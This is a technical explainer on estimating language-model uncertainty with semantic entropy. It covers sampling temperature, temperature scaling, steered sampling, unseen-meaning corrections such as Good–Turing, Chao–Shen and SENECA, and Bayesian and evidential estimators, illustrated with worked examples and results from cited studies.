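Real sampling software applies the temperature to each token, so the temperature's effect on meanings is less regular. Suppose an answer can start with one of four tokens. Three of them have a probability of 0.2 each and always lead to Vienna, while the fourth has a probability of 0.4 and always leads to Salzburg. At T = 1, the answer is Vienna in 60% of samples. At T = 0.5, the fourth token's probability rises to 0.57, so the answer is Salzburg in most samples.

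High temperatures also raise the probability of tokens that make no sense in context. A vocabulary can contain 100,000 tokens or more, and each of these bad tokens may have a tiny probability. Suppose that one good token has a probability of 99%, and 10,000 bad ones share the other 1% equally. The bad tokens' total probability rises to 9% at T = 1.2 and 50% at T = 1.5. If every step is like this, a ten-token answer avoids all the bad tokens 90% of the time at T = 1, but only 38% of the time at T = 1.2.

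Many systems can limit this problem with top-p sampling, which keeps only the most likely tokens up to a chosen total probability, such as 0.95. The cutoff can also remove a rare but genuine alternative, so any record of the settings should include both the cutoff and the temperature.

Researchers usually draw the main answer at a temperature of about 0.1 and the samples at 1.0. A temperature of 1.0 leaves the model's probabilities unchanged, so the share of samples in each cluster estimates how likely the model is to give an answer with that meaning.

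The best answer can differ between the two settings. In the example with four opening tokens, the main answer would almost always be Salzburg, although Vienna is the majority answer at T = 1. The entropy would then be a poor measure of the support for Salzburg. Checking whether the main answer belongs to the largest cluster detects such cases without further samples.

### What the experiments found

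In 2023, Kuhn and colleagues tested the effect of temperature with OPT models. Higher temperatures made the samples more diverse but less often correct, and semantic entropy had its highest AUROC at T = 0.5 on both TriviaQA and CoQA. At T = 1.5 on CoQA, many answers were nonsensical combinations of words from the supporting passage. In a hand check of 100 clustering decisions at that temperature, 61% were right, compared with over 92% at lower temperatures.

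The optimum of 0.5 may not apply to current systems. OPT was not trained to follow instructions, and the 2023 entropy formula gave a cluster with one sample as much weight as a cluster with seven. High temperatures produce more small clusters, so the old formula probably made high temperatures look worse than the current one would.

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Small Updates, Big Doubts*, compared three temperatures on about 2,000 TriviaQA questions. They drew ten samples per question from the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct. The table shows the AUROC of semantic entropy, of SelfCheckGPT, which counts how many samples support the main answer, and of the degree of uncertainty, which measures how closely the samples are connected in meaning.

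| Score | T = 0.6 | T = 0.8 | T = 1.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.816 | 0.826 | 0.821 |
| SelfCheckGPT | 0.842 | 0.862 | 0.874 |
| Degree of uncertainty | 0.850 | 0.866 | 0.870 |

For semantic entropy, the three temperatures are practically equivalent. SelfCheckGPT seems to improve more, with AUROC rising by 0.032 from T = 0.6 to T = 1.0, but part of that gain is due to chance. Its average AUROC over three random seeds at T = 1.0 was 0.859, with a standard deviation of 0.010, which is a gain of 0.017 over T = 0.6.

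Fine-tuning the model on 2,500 questions from the same dataset made a larger difference, raising the AUROC of semantic entropy by 0.03 to 0.06, depending on the temperature and training method. Hu and colleagues link this gain to more uniform answers. The standard deviation of answer length fell from 4.3 tokens to about 1.6. On SQuAD, where the answer is in the supporting passage, example answers in the prompt also made the lengths more uniform and raised the AUROC from 0.715 to 0.767 without any training. On TriviaQA and NQ-Open, the examples had neither effect. It therefore makes sense to settle the answer format before adjusting the temperature.

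The results vary more across different kinds of questions. Pawar, Ramanayake and colleagues (2026), in *From Tokens to Semantics*, tested temperatures of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0 and 1.2. Higher temperatures generally left fewer questions with a single meaning cluster, but they didn't consistently improve the AUROC. The clearest contrast came from a classifier that combines semantic entropy with token probabilities and learns from labelled answers:

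| Dataset | T = 0.5 | T = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA (ambiguous questions) | 0.700 | 0.461 |
| HotpotQA (questions that combine several facts) | 0.634 | 0.706 |

On AmbigQA, samples can differ because several answers are acceptable, so more variation isn't necessarily a sign of error. On HotpotQA, the share of questions whose samples all fell into one cluster dropped from 89% to 79% as the temperature rose. This gave the classifier more disagreement to use, but plain semantic entropy would still have been zero for that 79%. Some of these clusters may have contained different answers, because Pawar and colleagues grouped answers by the similarity of their embeddings, and two sentences that differ only in a name or date can have similar embeddings.

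These figures are also too noisy to identify a best temperature for either dataset, each of which had only about 200 questions. When Pawar and colleagues generated a new set of AmbigQA answers with GPT-4.1-mini, apparently at the same temperature of 1.0, the average AUROC of this type of classifier fell from about 0.55 to 0.46.

The newer results make 1.0 a reasonable default sampling temperature, but they don't support searching for small improvements around it without a large set of test questions.

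### Fitting the temperature to known answers

Lamb and colleagues chose the temperature by optimisation. Their method, temperature scaling, looks for the value that makes the correct answers most probable under the model:

$$\hat T = \arg\min_T \; -\sum_{(x,y)}\sum_t \ln p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $x$ is a question, $y$ is its reference answer, and $p_T(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability at temperature $T$ of the answer's token $y_t$, given the question and the earlier tokens. The model's weights don't change.

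As an example, suppose a model always gives its first choice a probability of 0.9 and its second choice 0.1, but the first choice is right only 70% of the time. The best temperature is the one that turns 0.9 into 0.7:

$$T = \frac{\ln(0.9/0.1)}{\ln(0.7/0.3)} = 2.6.$$

An overconfident model gets a fitted temperature above 1, and an underconfident model gets one below 1.

Lamb and colleagues fitted a separate temperature for each model and dataset, using about 60,000 training questions. They also tried a second objective that, when the model's first choice of token doesn't match the reference, instead rewards an even spread of probability over the whole vocabulary. They used another 2,000 questions to choose between the versions by Brier score, the average squared difference between an answer's confidence and its correctness (1 or 0). They chose separately for each confidence score, so the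 same model can have several fitted temperatures on one dataset.

For the tests, they drew ten samples for each of 2,000 further questions. The table gives the calibration error of the agreement score over meaning clusters. The fixed temperature is either 0.5 or 1.0, whichever had the lower error.

| Model | Dataset | Fitted temperature | Error, better fixed setting | Error, fitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
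| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | TriviaQA | 1.26 | 0.070 | 0.049 |
| | NQ | 2.00 | 0.158 | 0.057 |
| | SQuAD | 1.38 | 0.042 | 0.049 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | TriviaQA | 1.80 | 0.165 | 0.080 |
| | NQ | 2.41 | 0.319 | 0.155 |
| | SQuAD | 1.75 | 0.050 | 0.058 |
| Ministral, 8 billion | TriviaQA | 1.18 | 0.062 | 0.064 |
| | NQ | 1.70 | 0.087 | 0.055 |
| | SQuAD | 1.09 | 0.060 | 0.104 |

Fitting helped most on NQ, where the models answered fewer than half of the questions correctly. It didn't help on SQuAD, where they were right about 95% of the time and already well calibrated. With Llama, the improvement on NQ held at every budget tested, from 5 to 25 samples.

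The paper's tables label 0.5 as the better fixed temperature in most cases. This is hard to reconcile with fitted temperatures of 1 or more, so the labels may be swapped. The comparison with the fitted temperature doesn't depend on the labels, but these results are not good evidence for sampling at 0.5.

Fitting also improved the ranking of answers somewhat. For Qwen with a separate main answer, it raised the AUROC of discrete semantic entropy over the better fixed setting from 0.833 to 0.849 on TriviaQA, 0.749 to 0.758 on NQ and 0.653 to 0.707 on SQuAD. With the weighted formula, the AUROC on NQ fell from 0.745 to 0.737. The gain on SQuAD is the largest but also the least certain, because its test set contained only about 110 wrong answers.

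Two methods that are more flexible than a single temperature mostly did worse. One predicts a new temperature at every token position, and the other adjusts the score of each vocabulary item separately. Lamb and colleagues suggest that the first method adapts too closely to filler words, which have little effect on the meaning.

The fitted value also depends on the wording of the reference answers. If the reference is "Shylock" and the model tends to answer in a full sentence, the difference in style counts as a mistake and raises the fitted temperature. Lamb and colleagues reduced this problem by putting examples of short answers in the prompt.

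For users who only want more accurate probabilities of error, it is simpler to keep the temperature at 1 and convert the scores with a curve fitted to questions with known answers. A strictly increasing curve leaves the AUROC unchanged. Temperature scaling is more useful when the samples almost always agree, because no curve can separate questions that all have a score of zero.

### Choosing temperature and N together

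The earlier procedure for measuring the effect of N also works for several temperatures, with the same main answers throughout:

1. Fix the prompt, the answer format and any top-p cutoff before generating any answers.
2. Generate about 20 samples per question at each of a few temperatures, such as 0.6, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.3. Include the fitted temperature if there is one.
3. Read some clusters from the highest temperature, and drop that temperature if the answers are garbled or the clustering fails.
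4. Compute the AUROC and the calibration error for each combination of temperature and N.
5. Use half of the questions to choose the smallest N, at any temperature, whose results are close to the best. Confirm the choice on the other half, with a larger pool of samples at the chosen temperature.

With 800 questions, four temperatures and 20 samples, step 2 produces 64,000 answers. At $10 per million output tokens, that costs about $19 for 30-token answers and $6,400 for 10,000-token chains of thought. For a reasoning model, it may be better to test only the default temperature and one alternative. Users can't change the temperature of some commercial reasoning models.

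Small differences between temperatures are as hard to measure as small differences between values of N. The semantic entropy results of Hu and colleagues differ by at most 0.01 across temperatures, and with 800 questions a difference that small could easily be chance. When the results are this close, a temperature of 1.0 is the simplest choice because it requires no correction to the token probabilities.

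### Log-probabilities at the wrong temperature

Many inference systems return log-probabilities computed at temperature 1, whatever temperature they used for sampling. This affects the weighted form of semantic entropy, which uses those log-probabilities. Suppose a user samples the composer question at T = 0.5, the model has one wording per city, and the program counts each wording once. When all three cities have appeared, the returned probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the weighted entropy is 0.80 nats. The discrete entropy of the same samples approaches 0.35 nats, because Vienna makes up 91% of them. The two formulas should agree in the long run, but here the weighted one uses the distribution at T = 1 and the discrete one uses the distribution at T = 0.5.

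The same mismatch can undo part of temperature scaling. If the fitted temperature is 2 but the log-probabilities are computed at T = 1, the weights remain as overconfident as before.

Dividing a returned log-probability by T isn't enough to correct it, because the probabilities also need rescaling:

$$\ln p_T(i) = \frac{\ln p_1(i)}{T} - \ln \sum_j p_1(j)^{1/T}.$$

The sum covers the whole vocabulary, but a commercial service typically returns only the few most likely tokens at each step. Leaving out the rest makes little difference at low temperatures but can cause large errors at temperatures above 1, where unlikely tokens gain weight. People who run their own model can pass each finished answer through it once more and divide the raw scores by T. This takes much less computation than generating the answer, because the model processes all the answer's tokens in parallel.

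Requesting the same first token's log-probability at two temperatures shows which convention a system uses. If the reported values account for temperature, the log-probability of the token with probability 0.7 in the composer example should change from −0.36 at T = 1 to −0.10 at T = 0.5. If they ignore temperature, it stays the same. Discrete semantic entropy and the agreement score don't depend on the convention because they use only the text.

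### Steering samples towards different meanings

Raising the temperature varies the wording of answers as well as their meaning. Some decoding methods are more selective, but not all of them help. Kuhn and colleagues tried a form of beam search, which develops several candidate answers at once and favours the most probable. It nearly halved the diversity of the samples and lowered the AUROC from 0.758 to 0.735.

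Aichberger and colleagues designed a method for finding answers with different meanings. It starts from a finished answer and uses a small entailment model to estimate how much each token contributes to the meaning and which substitutes would change it most. The choice of substitute also depends on its probability under the language model, since an answer the model would never give is not evidence of its uncertainty. The method then replaces the chosen token, and the language model writes the rest of the answer.

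Because the program picks these answers deliberately, their frequencies no longer reflect the model's probabilities. Importance weighting corrects for this. If $p(s)$ is the model's probability of answer $s$ and $q(s)$ is the probability that the steered procedure produces it, then

$$w(s) = \frac{p(s)}{q(s)}, \qquad \hat P(C_i) = \frac{\sum_{s \in C_i} w(s)}{\sum_{j=1}^{N} w(s_j)}.$$

Suppose the program makes the model start one answer with each of the three cities. Counting the answers equally would give an entropy of ln 3, or 1.10 nats. Because the program forces each opening, each answer is instead weighted by the model's own probability for that opening (0.7, 0.2 or 0.1), which gives the correct entropy of 0.80 nats. This correction can't make up for a missing answer. If the program never tries Graz, the other two weights rescale to 0.78 and 0.22, and the entropy comes out at 0.53 nats.

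In this ideal case, three steered answers find all three cities, which would take about twelve random draws on average at T = 1. A real program won't always pick the right token, so it will usually save fewer draws. Aichberger and colleagues report better error detection than with ordinary sampling, using less computation, but they used OPT models. Steering also requires token probabilities and control over how each answer begins, which many commercial services don't offer.

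The same weights can correct for a high sampling temperature. Sampling the composer question at T = 2 reduces the chance of missing Graz in five samples from 59% to 33%. Weights of 1.34 for Vienna, 0.72 for Salzburg and 0.51 for Graz then restore the original probabilities on average. This works for one-word answers but quickly becomes unreliable for longer ones, because an answer's weight is the product of its tokens' weights. If every token has a weight of 1.2 in one 30-token answer and 0.9 in another, the first answer counts about 5,600 times as much as the second.

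Neither approach helps much when the model is almost certain of a wrong answer. Pawar and colleagues make this point about steered generation and other ways of adding variety to the samples. Steering can force a different answer, but the model gives that answer so little probability that its weight and its effect on the entropy will be close to zero.

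## Correcting for answers the sample missed

Since the 1940s, statisticians have studied the unseen-species problem, which is to estimate how many species are missing from a sample, such as the insects an ecologist has trapped. Their methods can also estimate how many meanings are missing from a sample of a language model's answers, if each answer is treated as an insect and each meaning as a species.

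The main clue is the number of meanings that appear exactly once, $f_1$. Set aside one of the N samples and look at the other N − 1. The meaning of the sample set aside is new to them only if no other sample shares it. The share $f_1/N$ therefore shows how often one more answer would have brought a new meaning, and it serves as an estimate of the probability that the sample missed. The rest is the Good–Turing estimate of coverage:

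$$\hat C = 1 - \frac{f_1}{N}.$$

In the composer example, six of the ten answers are Vienna, two are Salzburg, one is Graz and one is Linz. Two meanings appear only once, so the estimated coverage is 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. The other 20% of the probability should belong to cities that haven't come up.

On average, $f_1/N$ slightly overestimates the missing probability after N samples, because it equals the expected missing probability after N − 1. McCabe and Huang cite a proof that the two expected values differ by at most 1/N. The difference is usually much smaller. For a model that gives three cities probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, the expected missing probability is 0.066 after nine samples and 0.056 after ten. Chance causes larger errors, since with ten samples the estimate can only move in steps of 0.1.

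Coverage also leads to an estimate of the number of meanings. If $k$ meanings have appeared, the estimate is

$$\hat K = \frac{k}{\hat C} = \frac{kN}{N - f_1},$$

which is 4/0.8 = 5 for the composer. This assumes that the unseen meanings are as probable as the seen ones on average. If the missing 20% consisted of cities with a probability of 2% each, there would be ten of them instead of one.

### From coverage to entropy

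In 2003, the ecological statisticians Anne Chao and Tsung-Jen Shen introduced a two-step method that uses coverage to estimate entropy. The first step multiplies each observed share by the coverage, because the shares add up to 1 even though the seen meanings have only about 80% of the probability. The composer's shares of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 become 0.48, 0.16, 0.08 and 0.08.

The second step makes up for the meanings that are absent. A meaning with probability $p$ appears in a sample of N with probability $1-(1-p)^N$. For $p = 0.08$ and N = 10 this is 57%, so each such meaning that does appear stands for 1/0.57, or about 1.8, meanings of its kind. Dividing each term of the entropy by the chance of seeing it gives

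$$\hat H = -\sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{\hat C \hat p_i \ln(\hat C \hat p_i)}{1-(1-\hat C \hat p_i)^N},$$

where $\hat p_i$ is the observed share of meaning $i$. If the true probabilities were known, this weighting would make the sum correct on average.

For the composer, Vienna contributes 0.35 nats, Salzburg 0.36, and Graz and Linz 0.36 each. The total is 1.42, compared with 1.09 for the plain discrete semantic entropy.

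A single corrected score can still be far from the true value. The table applies the formula to every result that five samples can give when the true probabilities are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1.

| Cluster sizes, N = 5 | Probability | Plain entropy (nats) | Chao–Shen (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17% | 0 | 0 |
| 4, 1 | 37% | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 3, 2 | 22% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
| 3, 1, 1 | 15% | 0.95 | 1.49 |
| 2, 2, 1 | 10% | 1.05 | 1.36 |
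| Average (true value 0.80) | | 0.58 | 0.80 |
| Standard deviation | | 0.32 | 0.46 |

The correction removes almost all of the bias here, partly by luck. But it increases the scatter, and the typical error (the root mean square) rises from 0.39 to 0.46 nats. For a question with only three possible answers, the plain estimate is therefore more accurate at N = 5, despite its bias.

The Chao–Shen correction also doesn't help in two common cases. If all the samples agree, the score stays at zero. If they all differ, the estimated coverage is zero and the formula is undefined. Two samples must either agree or differ, so the correction is useless at N = 2.

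### The size of the error in real models

McCabe and colleagues measured how far the plain estimate falls short in practice. They tested five open models with 3.8 to 12 billion parameters, from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Phi families, on four datasets. Three were HotpotQA, SQuAD and BioASQ, whose biomedical questions have up to 15 reference answers. They wrote the fourth, POTATO, with GPT-4 Turbo. It contains 131 questions, such as a request to name one piece by Beethoven, that have several correct answers.

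A model's true semantic entropy is unknown, so the reference was the weighted semantic entropy of 100 samples. At practical sample sizes, the plain discrete estimate was below this reference on average. The weighted estimate was too low by nearly the same amount, so using token probabilities in the standard way doesn't solve the problem.

Their own estimator changes the way coverage is calculated. It starts from a graph in which every answer is a point and an entailment model scores how strongly each pair of answers imply each other. A formula based on the graph's eigenvalues $\lambda_i$, which they take from earlier work by Lin, Trivedi and Sun, turns these scores into a number of meanings:

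$$U = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \max(0, 1-\lambda_i).$$

If every score is 0 or 1 and the scores are consistent, U equals the number of clusters. Intermediate scores can make U a fraction. For example, if each pair among ten answers scores 0.9, and each answer counts as a perfect match for itself, U is 1.1. The hybrid estimate of the number of meanings is the larger of U and the Good–Turing estimate. When all the answers differ, the Good–Turing estimate is undefined, so the hybrid estimate is U. The hybrid entropy uses the Chao–Shen formula with $k/\hat K$ as the coverage.

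The table shows the mean squared difference from the reference at N = 10 for two of the models.

| Model | Dataset | Plain | Chao–Shen | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | HotpotQA | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| | SQuAD | 0.68 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| | POTATO | 0.39 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| | BioASQ | 1.64 | 0.96 | 0.78 |
| Mistral, 7 billion | HotpotQA | 0.59 | 0.46 | 0.39 |
| | SQuAD | 1.37 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
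| | POTATO | 1.71 | 0.94 | 0.71 |
| | BioASQ | 2.04 | 1.31 | 0.73 |

The hybrid had the smallest error for all 20 combinations of model and dataset, but its errors were still large. On BioASQ with Gemma 2, the typical error fell from about 1.3 nats to 0.9, compared with a maximum of 2.3 nats for the plain score from ten samples. Ten samples contain too little information for any formula to determine the entropy of a question with dozens of possible answers.

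The 100-sample reference is also an estimate with a downward bias. With fifty equally likely meanings, the plain entropy of 100 samples is 0.28 nats too low on average. McCabe and colleagues justify using 100 samples by showing that each additional ten samples added little information well before the hundredth. The reference is therefore reasonable for most questions, but the true errors of the plain estimate are probably somewhat larger than those in the table.

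The paper also defines coverage as the share of all possible meanings that have appeared in the sample. The usual definition, which McCabe and Huang adopt in their later paper, is the share of the probability that belongs to those meanings. For example, a sample that contains Vienna and Salzburg but not Graz covers two thirds of the meanings but 90% of the probability. The Good–Turing formula estimates the share of probability, while $k/\hat K$ estimates the share of meanings. The two shares are equal only if seen and unseen meanings are equally probable on average. Seen meanings are usually more probable, so the hybrid tends to correct more strongly than the theory behind Chao–Shen justifies. That may have helped in these tests, because the plain estimates were so low.

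Strong corrections can also overshoot. For three POTATO questions, the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 gave only two meanings in 100 samples, and the rarer one appeared among the first ten. The reference was below 0.05 nats, but the hybrid estimate was about ten times as high. Chao–Shen can overshoot in the same way, because it assumes that an answer seen only once is a sign of many more that the sample missed. Suppose a model has only two answers and gives one of them 1% of the time, so its true entropy is 0.06 nats. If the rare answer appears once in ten samples, the uncorrected estimate is 0.33 and the corrected one is 0.53.

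### Why counting meanings works for ranking

McCabe and colleagues then tested how well eleven scores detect errors on three of the datasets, excluding POTATO. They compared the scores' AUROCs in pairs and used the wins to compute a rating for each score, much like a chess rating. They also computed an interval for each score's rank.

U (ranks 1 to 3), the hybrid number of meanings (1 to 4) and kernel language entropy (1 to 3) could each plausibly be ranked first. Kernel language entropy is a more complicated measure that also uses a graph of the answers. The hybrid entropy came fourth or fifth. The plain entropy, the weighted entropy, Chao–Shen, the number of clusters and the Good–Turing number of meanings shared ranks 7 to 11.

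The count did better than an entropy, which also uses the size of each cluster. AUROC depends only on the order of the questions, and a model that is guessing tends to produce more meanings, so a count can rank them well. The plain number of clusters ranked the questions about as well as the plain entropy, which suggests that cluster sizes add less than one might expect.

Correcting for unseen meanings with the Good–Turing formula alone brought no clear gain for either the count or the entropy. The three leading scores also all use the entailment model's judgments about every pair of answers, which probably explains most of their advantage. When ten answers all belong to one cluster, the plain entropy and the Chao–Shen entropy are both zero, but U can be 1.1 for one such question and 1.4 for another, depending on how clearly the answers match. The hybrid entropy for U = 1.1 is 0.09. These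 scores can therefore rank questions that are tied at zero under the other methods, and such questions are common.

Building the graph requires scoring every pair of answers in both directions, so ten samples take 90 checks even when all the answers agree. A small entailment model is therefore the sensible choice of judge.

### Reading the missing probability from the model

When the model's token probabilities are available, we can measure more directly how much the sample missed. The probability of a complete answer is the product of its token probabilities. Adding these products over the distinct answers in the sample and subtracting the sum from 1 gives the total probability of the answers it missed. *On the Role of Unobserved Sequences on Sample-based Uncertainty Quantification for LLMs* (Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and Fukuda, 2025) uses this probability by itself as an uncertainty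 score.

The probability of each answer has to include the token that marks its end. In an example from Ciosek and colleagues, a model asked for the location of St Peter's Basilica begins with "vatican" with probability 0.8. It then stops with probability 0.6 or adds "city" with probability 0.4. The answer "vatican" therefore has a probability of 0.8 × 0.6 = 0.48 and "vatican city" has 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32, which leaves 0.20 for all other answers. Without the end token, the two answers would have probabilities of 0.8 and 0.32, and the remainder would be −0.12. They found and fixed a mistake of this kind in the original semantic entropy code. The calculation also can't use length normalisation, which is part of the standard weighted formula, because normalised probabilities don't add up to 1.

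On 500 TriviaQA questions with Falcon Instruct (40 billion parameters), the unobserved probability detected errors about as well as naive entropy. It worked nearly as well with one sample as with several, while the entropies needed more samples to perform their best. A version with length normalisation and no end token performed worst, and its performance fell as the number of samples grew.

The score doesn't depend on how probability is divided among the answers already seen. If a model splits nearly all its probability equally between Vienna and Salzburg, the unobserved probability is near zero once both have appeared, even though neither answer is more likely. The score also counts unseen wordings of a familiar answer as missing, so it overstates uncertainty when a model consistently gives the same answer in different words.

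A follow-up by Kunitomo-Jacquin, Marrese-Taylor and colleagues (2026), *Evidential Semantic Entropy for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, combines the remainder with the clusters. In the paper's example, the question is whose coronation a march by William Walton was written for. Five samples name George VI twice, Edward VIII once, "queen elizabeth" once and "queen elizabeth ii" once. These answers have a total probability of 0.8 in one scenario and 0.4 in another. Weighted semantic entropy rescales the probabilities to add up to 1, and the relative sizes of the clusters are the same, so it is 1.07 nats in both scenarios.

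Evidential semantic entropy skips the rescaling. It uses evidence theory, an extension of probability theory that can assign probability to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. It assigns the missing probability, 0.2 or 0.6, to the set of all possible meanings. The probability of an imprecise answer such as "queen elizabeth" goes to a set with two members, Elizabeth II and any other Elizabeth. The method then splits each set's probability equally among its members to compute an entropy, which is 1.27 nats in the first scenario and 1.52 in the second.

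The experiments covered ten models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families and four datasets, with five samples per question and a prompt that asked for the briefest possible answers. Averaged over the 40 model-dataset combinations, evidential semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.793, compared with 0.775 for weighted semantic entropy and 0.756 for the unobserved probability alone. The unobserved probability was about as good as semantic entropy for the five base models (0.780 and 0.782) but clearly worse for the five instruction-tuned ones (0.731 and 0.767). This may be because tuned models vary their wording more, even when the prompt asks for short answers. Evidential semantic entropy beat semantic entropy by 2.0 points for the base models and 1.7 for the tuned ones.

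Two of the paper's TriviaQA examples suggest where the gain comes from. Falcon correctly named albedo as the measure of a body's reflective ability, and wrongly named Charles Dickens, rather than Wilkie Collins, as the creator of Sergeant Cuff. Semantic entropy was zero for both answers, but the unobserved probability was 0.10 for the right answer and 0.20 for the wrong one, so the evidential scores were 0.20 and 0.33 nats.

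Both methods suit only short answers. If each token has a probability of 0.9, a three-token answer has a probability of 0.73 and a twenty-token sentence has a probability of 0.12. When answers are full sentences, the samples therefore miss nearly all the probability for every question. For a reasoning model, the probability of the final answer given one chain of thought is a poor estimate of its probability over all chains.

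### A Bayesian estimate

Ciosek and colleagues use the same token probabilities more cautiously. They treat the model's distribution over meanings as unknown and average the entropy over every distribution that could have produced the sample.

The first handles the cluster counts. Suppose the number of possible meanings, K, is known. Before any samples, the method assumes a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way of expressing a belief about a set of probabilities that add up to 1. It gives every meaning a starting count of 0.5, and each sample adds 1 to the count of its meaning. For the clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1 with K = 5, the counts become 6.5, 2.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 0.5, so the unseen fifth city has an expected probability of 0.5/12.5, or 4%. The average entropy under this belief has an exact formula:

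$$E[h] = \psi(A+1) - \sum_{j=1}^{K} \frac{a_j}{A}\,\psi(a_j+1),$$

where the $a_j$ are the updated counts, A is their sum and $\psi$ is the digamma function, which is close to the logarithm for large arguments. The result is 1.16 nats. It depends heavily on K, falling to 1.07 for K = 4 and rising to 1.57 for K = 10.

The second part uses the token probabilities. A meaning is at least as probable as all of its observed wordings together. If the model wrote exactly "Vienna" with probability 0.65, the method discards any distribution that gives the meaning Vienna less than 0.65. Unseen wordings only make this lower bound weaker. The exact formula no longer applies with this restriction, so the program averages over random draws from the permitted distributions. This takes very little time compared with generating another answer.

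K is unknown in practice, so the third part puts a prior on it. Ciosek and colleagues set aside 200 questions per dataset to fit this prior, and counted how many meanings appeared among 100 answers to each. For a new question, they rule out any K smaller than the number of meanings already seen and average the entropy over the remaining values, weighted by how common each K was in the fitting questions. The sample doesn't affect the weights in any other way, so ten identical answers leave the same belief about K as one answer does, even though they are good evidence that K is small.

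The last part decides how many samples to draw. The same calculation gives a variance for the entropy, which shows how uncertain the estimate still is, and the program keeps sampling while this variance is above a chosen target. The paper reverses the inequality in both the formula and the pseudocode, so that sampling continues until the variance exceeds the target. Its explanation that a looser target needs fewer samples only makes sense with the inequality corrected. Under the corrected rule, a question whose first answer has a probability of 0.95 may need no second sample, while one whose first answer has a probability of 0.1 gets several.

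The table shows the AUROC with a fixed N, averaged over the four datasets, next to the plain discrete entropy of the same samples.

| Model | Bayesian, N = 1 | Plain, N = 2 | Bayesian, N = 2 | Plain, N = 5 | Bayesian, N = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.76 | 0.77 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| Mistral Small, 24 billion | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.73 | 0.76 | 0.77 |

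At N = 2, the Bayesian estimate scores 0.06 to 0.08 higher than plain entropy, which for the two Llama models makes it nearly as good as plain entropy with five samples. At N = 5 the gain is only 0.01 to 0.02, and by N = 8 it has disappeared in some cases, such as Mistral on TriviaQA (0.699, compared with 0.702 for plain entropy). The method is therefore most useful when only two or three samples can be drawn, and adds little at ten.

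Using the adaptive rule to draw an average of N samples per question generally worked better than drawing exactly N for every question. Ciosek and colleagues report that, across the datasets, their approach needs 59% as many samples as the standard estimators to reach the same AUROC, which would mean about six samples per question instead of ten. The figure was 53% in an earlier version of the paper.

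The method works even with one sample, where the plain entropy is always zero, because it also uses the answer's probability. If there are three possible meanings and the model wrote its answer with probability 0.95, the entropy can't be above 0.23 nats. If the probability was 0.3, the entropy could be as high as 1.10. With one sample, the cluster counts and the prior on K are the same for every question, so the method's ranking of questions is close to a ranking by the probability of one randomly drawn answer. Ranking by the unobserved probability amounts to the same thing at N = 1.

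This also explains why one sample isn't always enough. For Mistral, the probability of the main answer, which needs no extra samples, beat the one-sample Bayesian estimate on three of the four datasets. On NQ, its AUROC was 0.695, compared with 0.635 for the Bayesian estimate. Even with adaptive sampling, the Bayesian estimate needed an average of three samples on Mistral to overtake the methods that don't use entropy.

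Setting up the prior requires 20,000 generated answers for each combination of model and dataset, but no reference answers. Generating them costs $6 at 30 tokens per answer and $10 per million tokens. The starting count of 0.5 hardly matters, since 0.1 and 1.0 gave similar results for Llama 2 on TriviaQA.

### When a more accurate entropy finds more errors

*SENECA* gives the clearest evidence that a more accurate estimator can fail to be better at detecting errors, because McCabe and Huang tested the same estimators on both. Their method replaces the Good–Turing estimate of the missing probability, which depends on the singletons alone. For a candidate value $m$, it scales the observed shares by $1-m$, divides $m$ equally among the meanings thought to be missing, and calculates how much probability a sample of N would miss on average under that distribution. It then chooses the $m$ that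 equals this average. For clusters of 6, 2, 1 and 1, this gives 0.13 if one meaning is missing and 0.20 if three are. A separate estimator supplies the number of missing meanings, and the chosen $m$ goes into the Chao–Shen formula.

In simulations with N = 10 and known distributions, the improvement was large. The table gives the typical error in nats for Zipf distributions, whose probabilities are proportional to 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

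| Number of meanings | Plain | Chao–Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 10 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 20 to 50 | 1.10 | 0.68 | 0.60 |

McCabe and Huang then used the estimators to detect wrong answers from five language models with up to 32 billion parameters on six datasets. SENECA, Chao–Shen and three other corrected estimators all beat the plain entropy, but their average AUROCs were within 0.0006 of each other. One of them, the James–Stein estimator, did about as well as SENECA even though its typical error in the second row of the simulation was much larger (0.98 versus 0.60). The best detector overall was again U, which isn't an entropy. The hybrid entropy came second, and a version of SENECA that takes its number of meanings from U came third.

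A correction that keeps the questions in the same order leaves the AUROC unchanged, no matter how accurate the new scores are. Correcting the bias often keeps the order the same, because the questions with many possible answers, whose scores are underestimated the most, already have the highest uncorrected scores.

The Chao–Shen correction does change how some questions rank. In the table for five samples, answers split 4 and 1 score lower than answers split 3 and 2 on the plain measure (0.50 against 0.67) but higher after the correction (0.79 against 0.71). This helps only if the 4 and 1 split is the better sign of an error. A single odd answer may mean that more sampling would turn up many other wrong answers, or it may be a rare mistake on a question the model usually gets right. The small differences in AUROC suggest that the two cases roughly balance.

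The methods that improved detection more clearly all use information that the cluster counts lack. U and the hybrid use how strongly the answers match, while the Bayesian and evidential estimates use the answers' probabilities. Each can distinguish between questions whose samples all agree, whereas Chao–Shen and SENECA give all such questions a score of zero. The extra information also helps more when N is small and ties are frequent. *Mind the Unseen Mass* (2026) fits this pattern. Its score, SHADE, combines Good–Turing coverage with a measure computed from a graph of the answers and a correction for small samples, and it gains most at the smallest sample budgets.

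For someone who only wants to rank answers by risk, the choice of estimate therefore depends on what the model's provider returns. If it returns only text, U is a good replacement for the plain entropy and needs no extra samples. If it also returns token probabilities and the answers are short, the Bayesian estimate makes better use of two or three samples.

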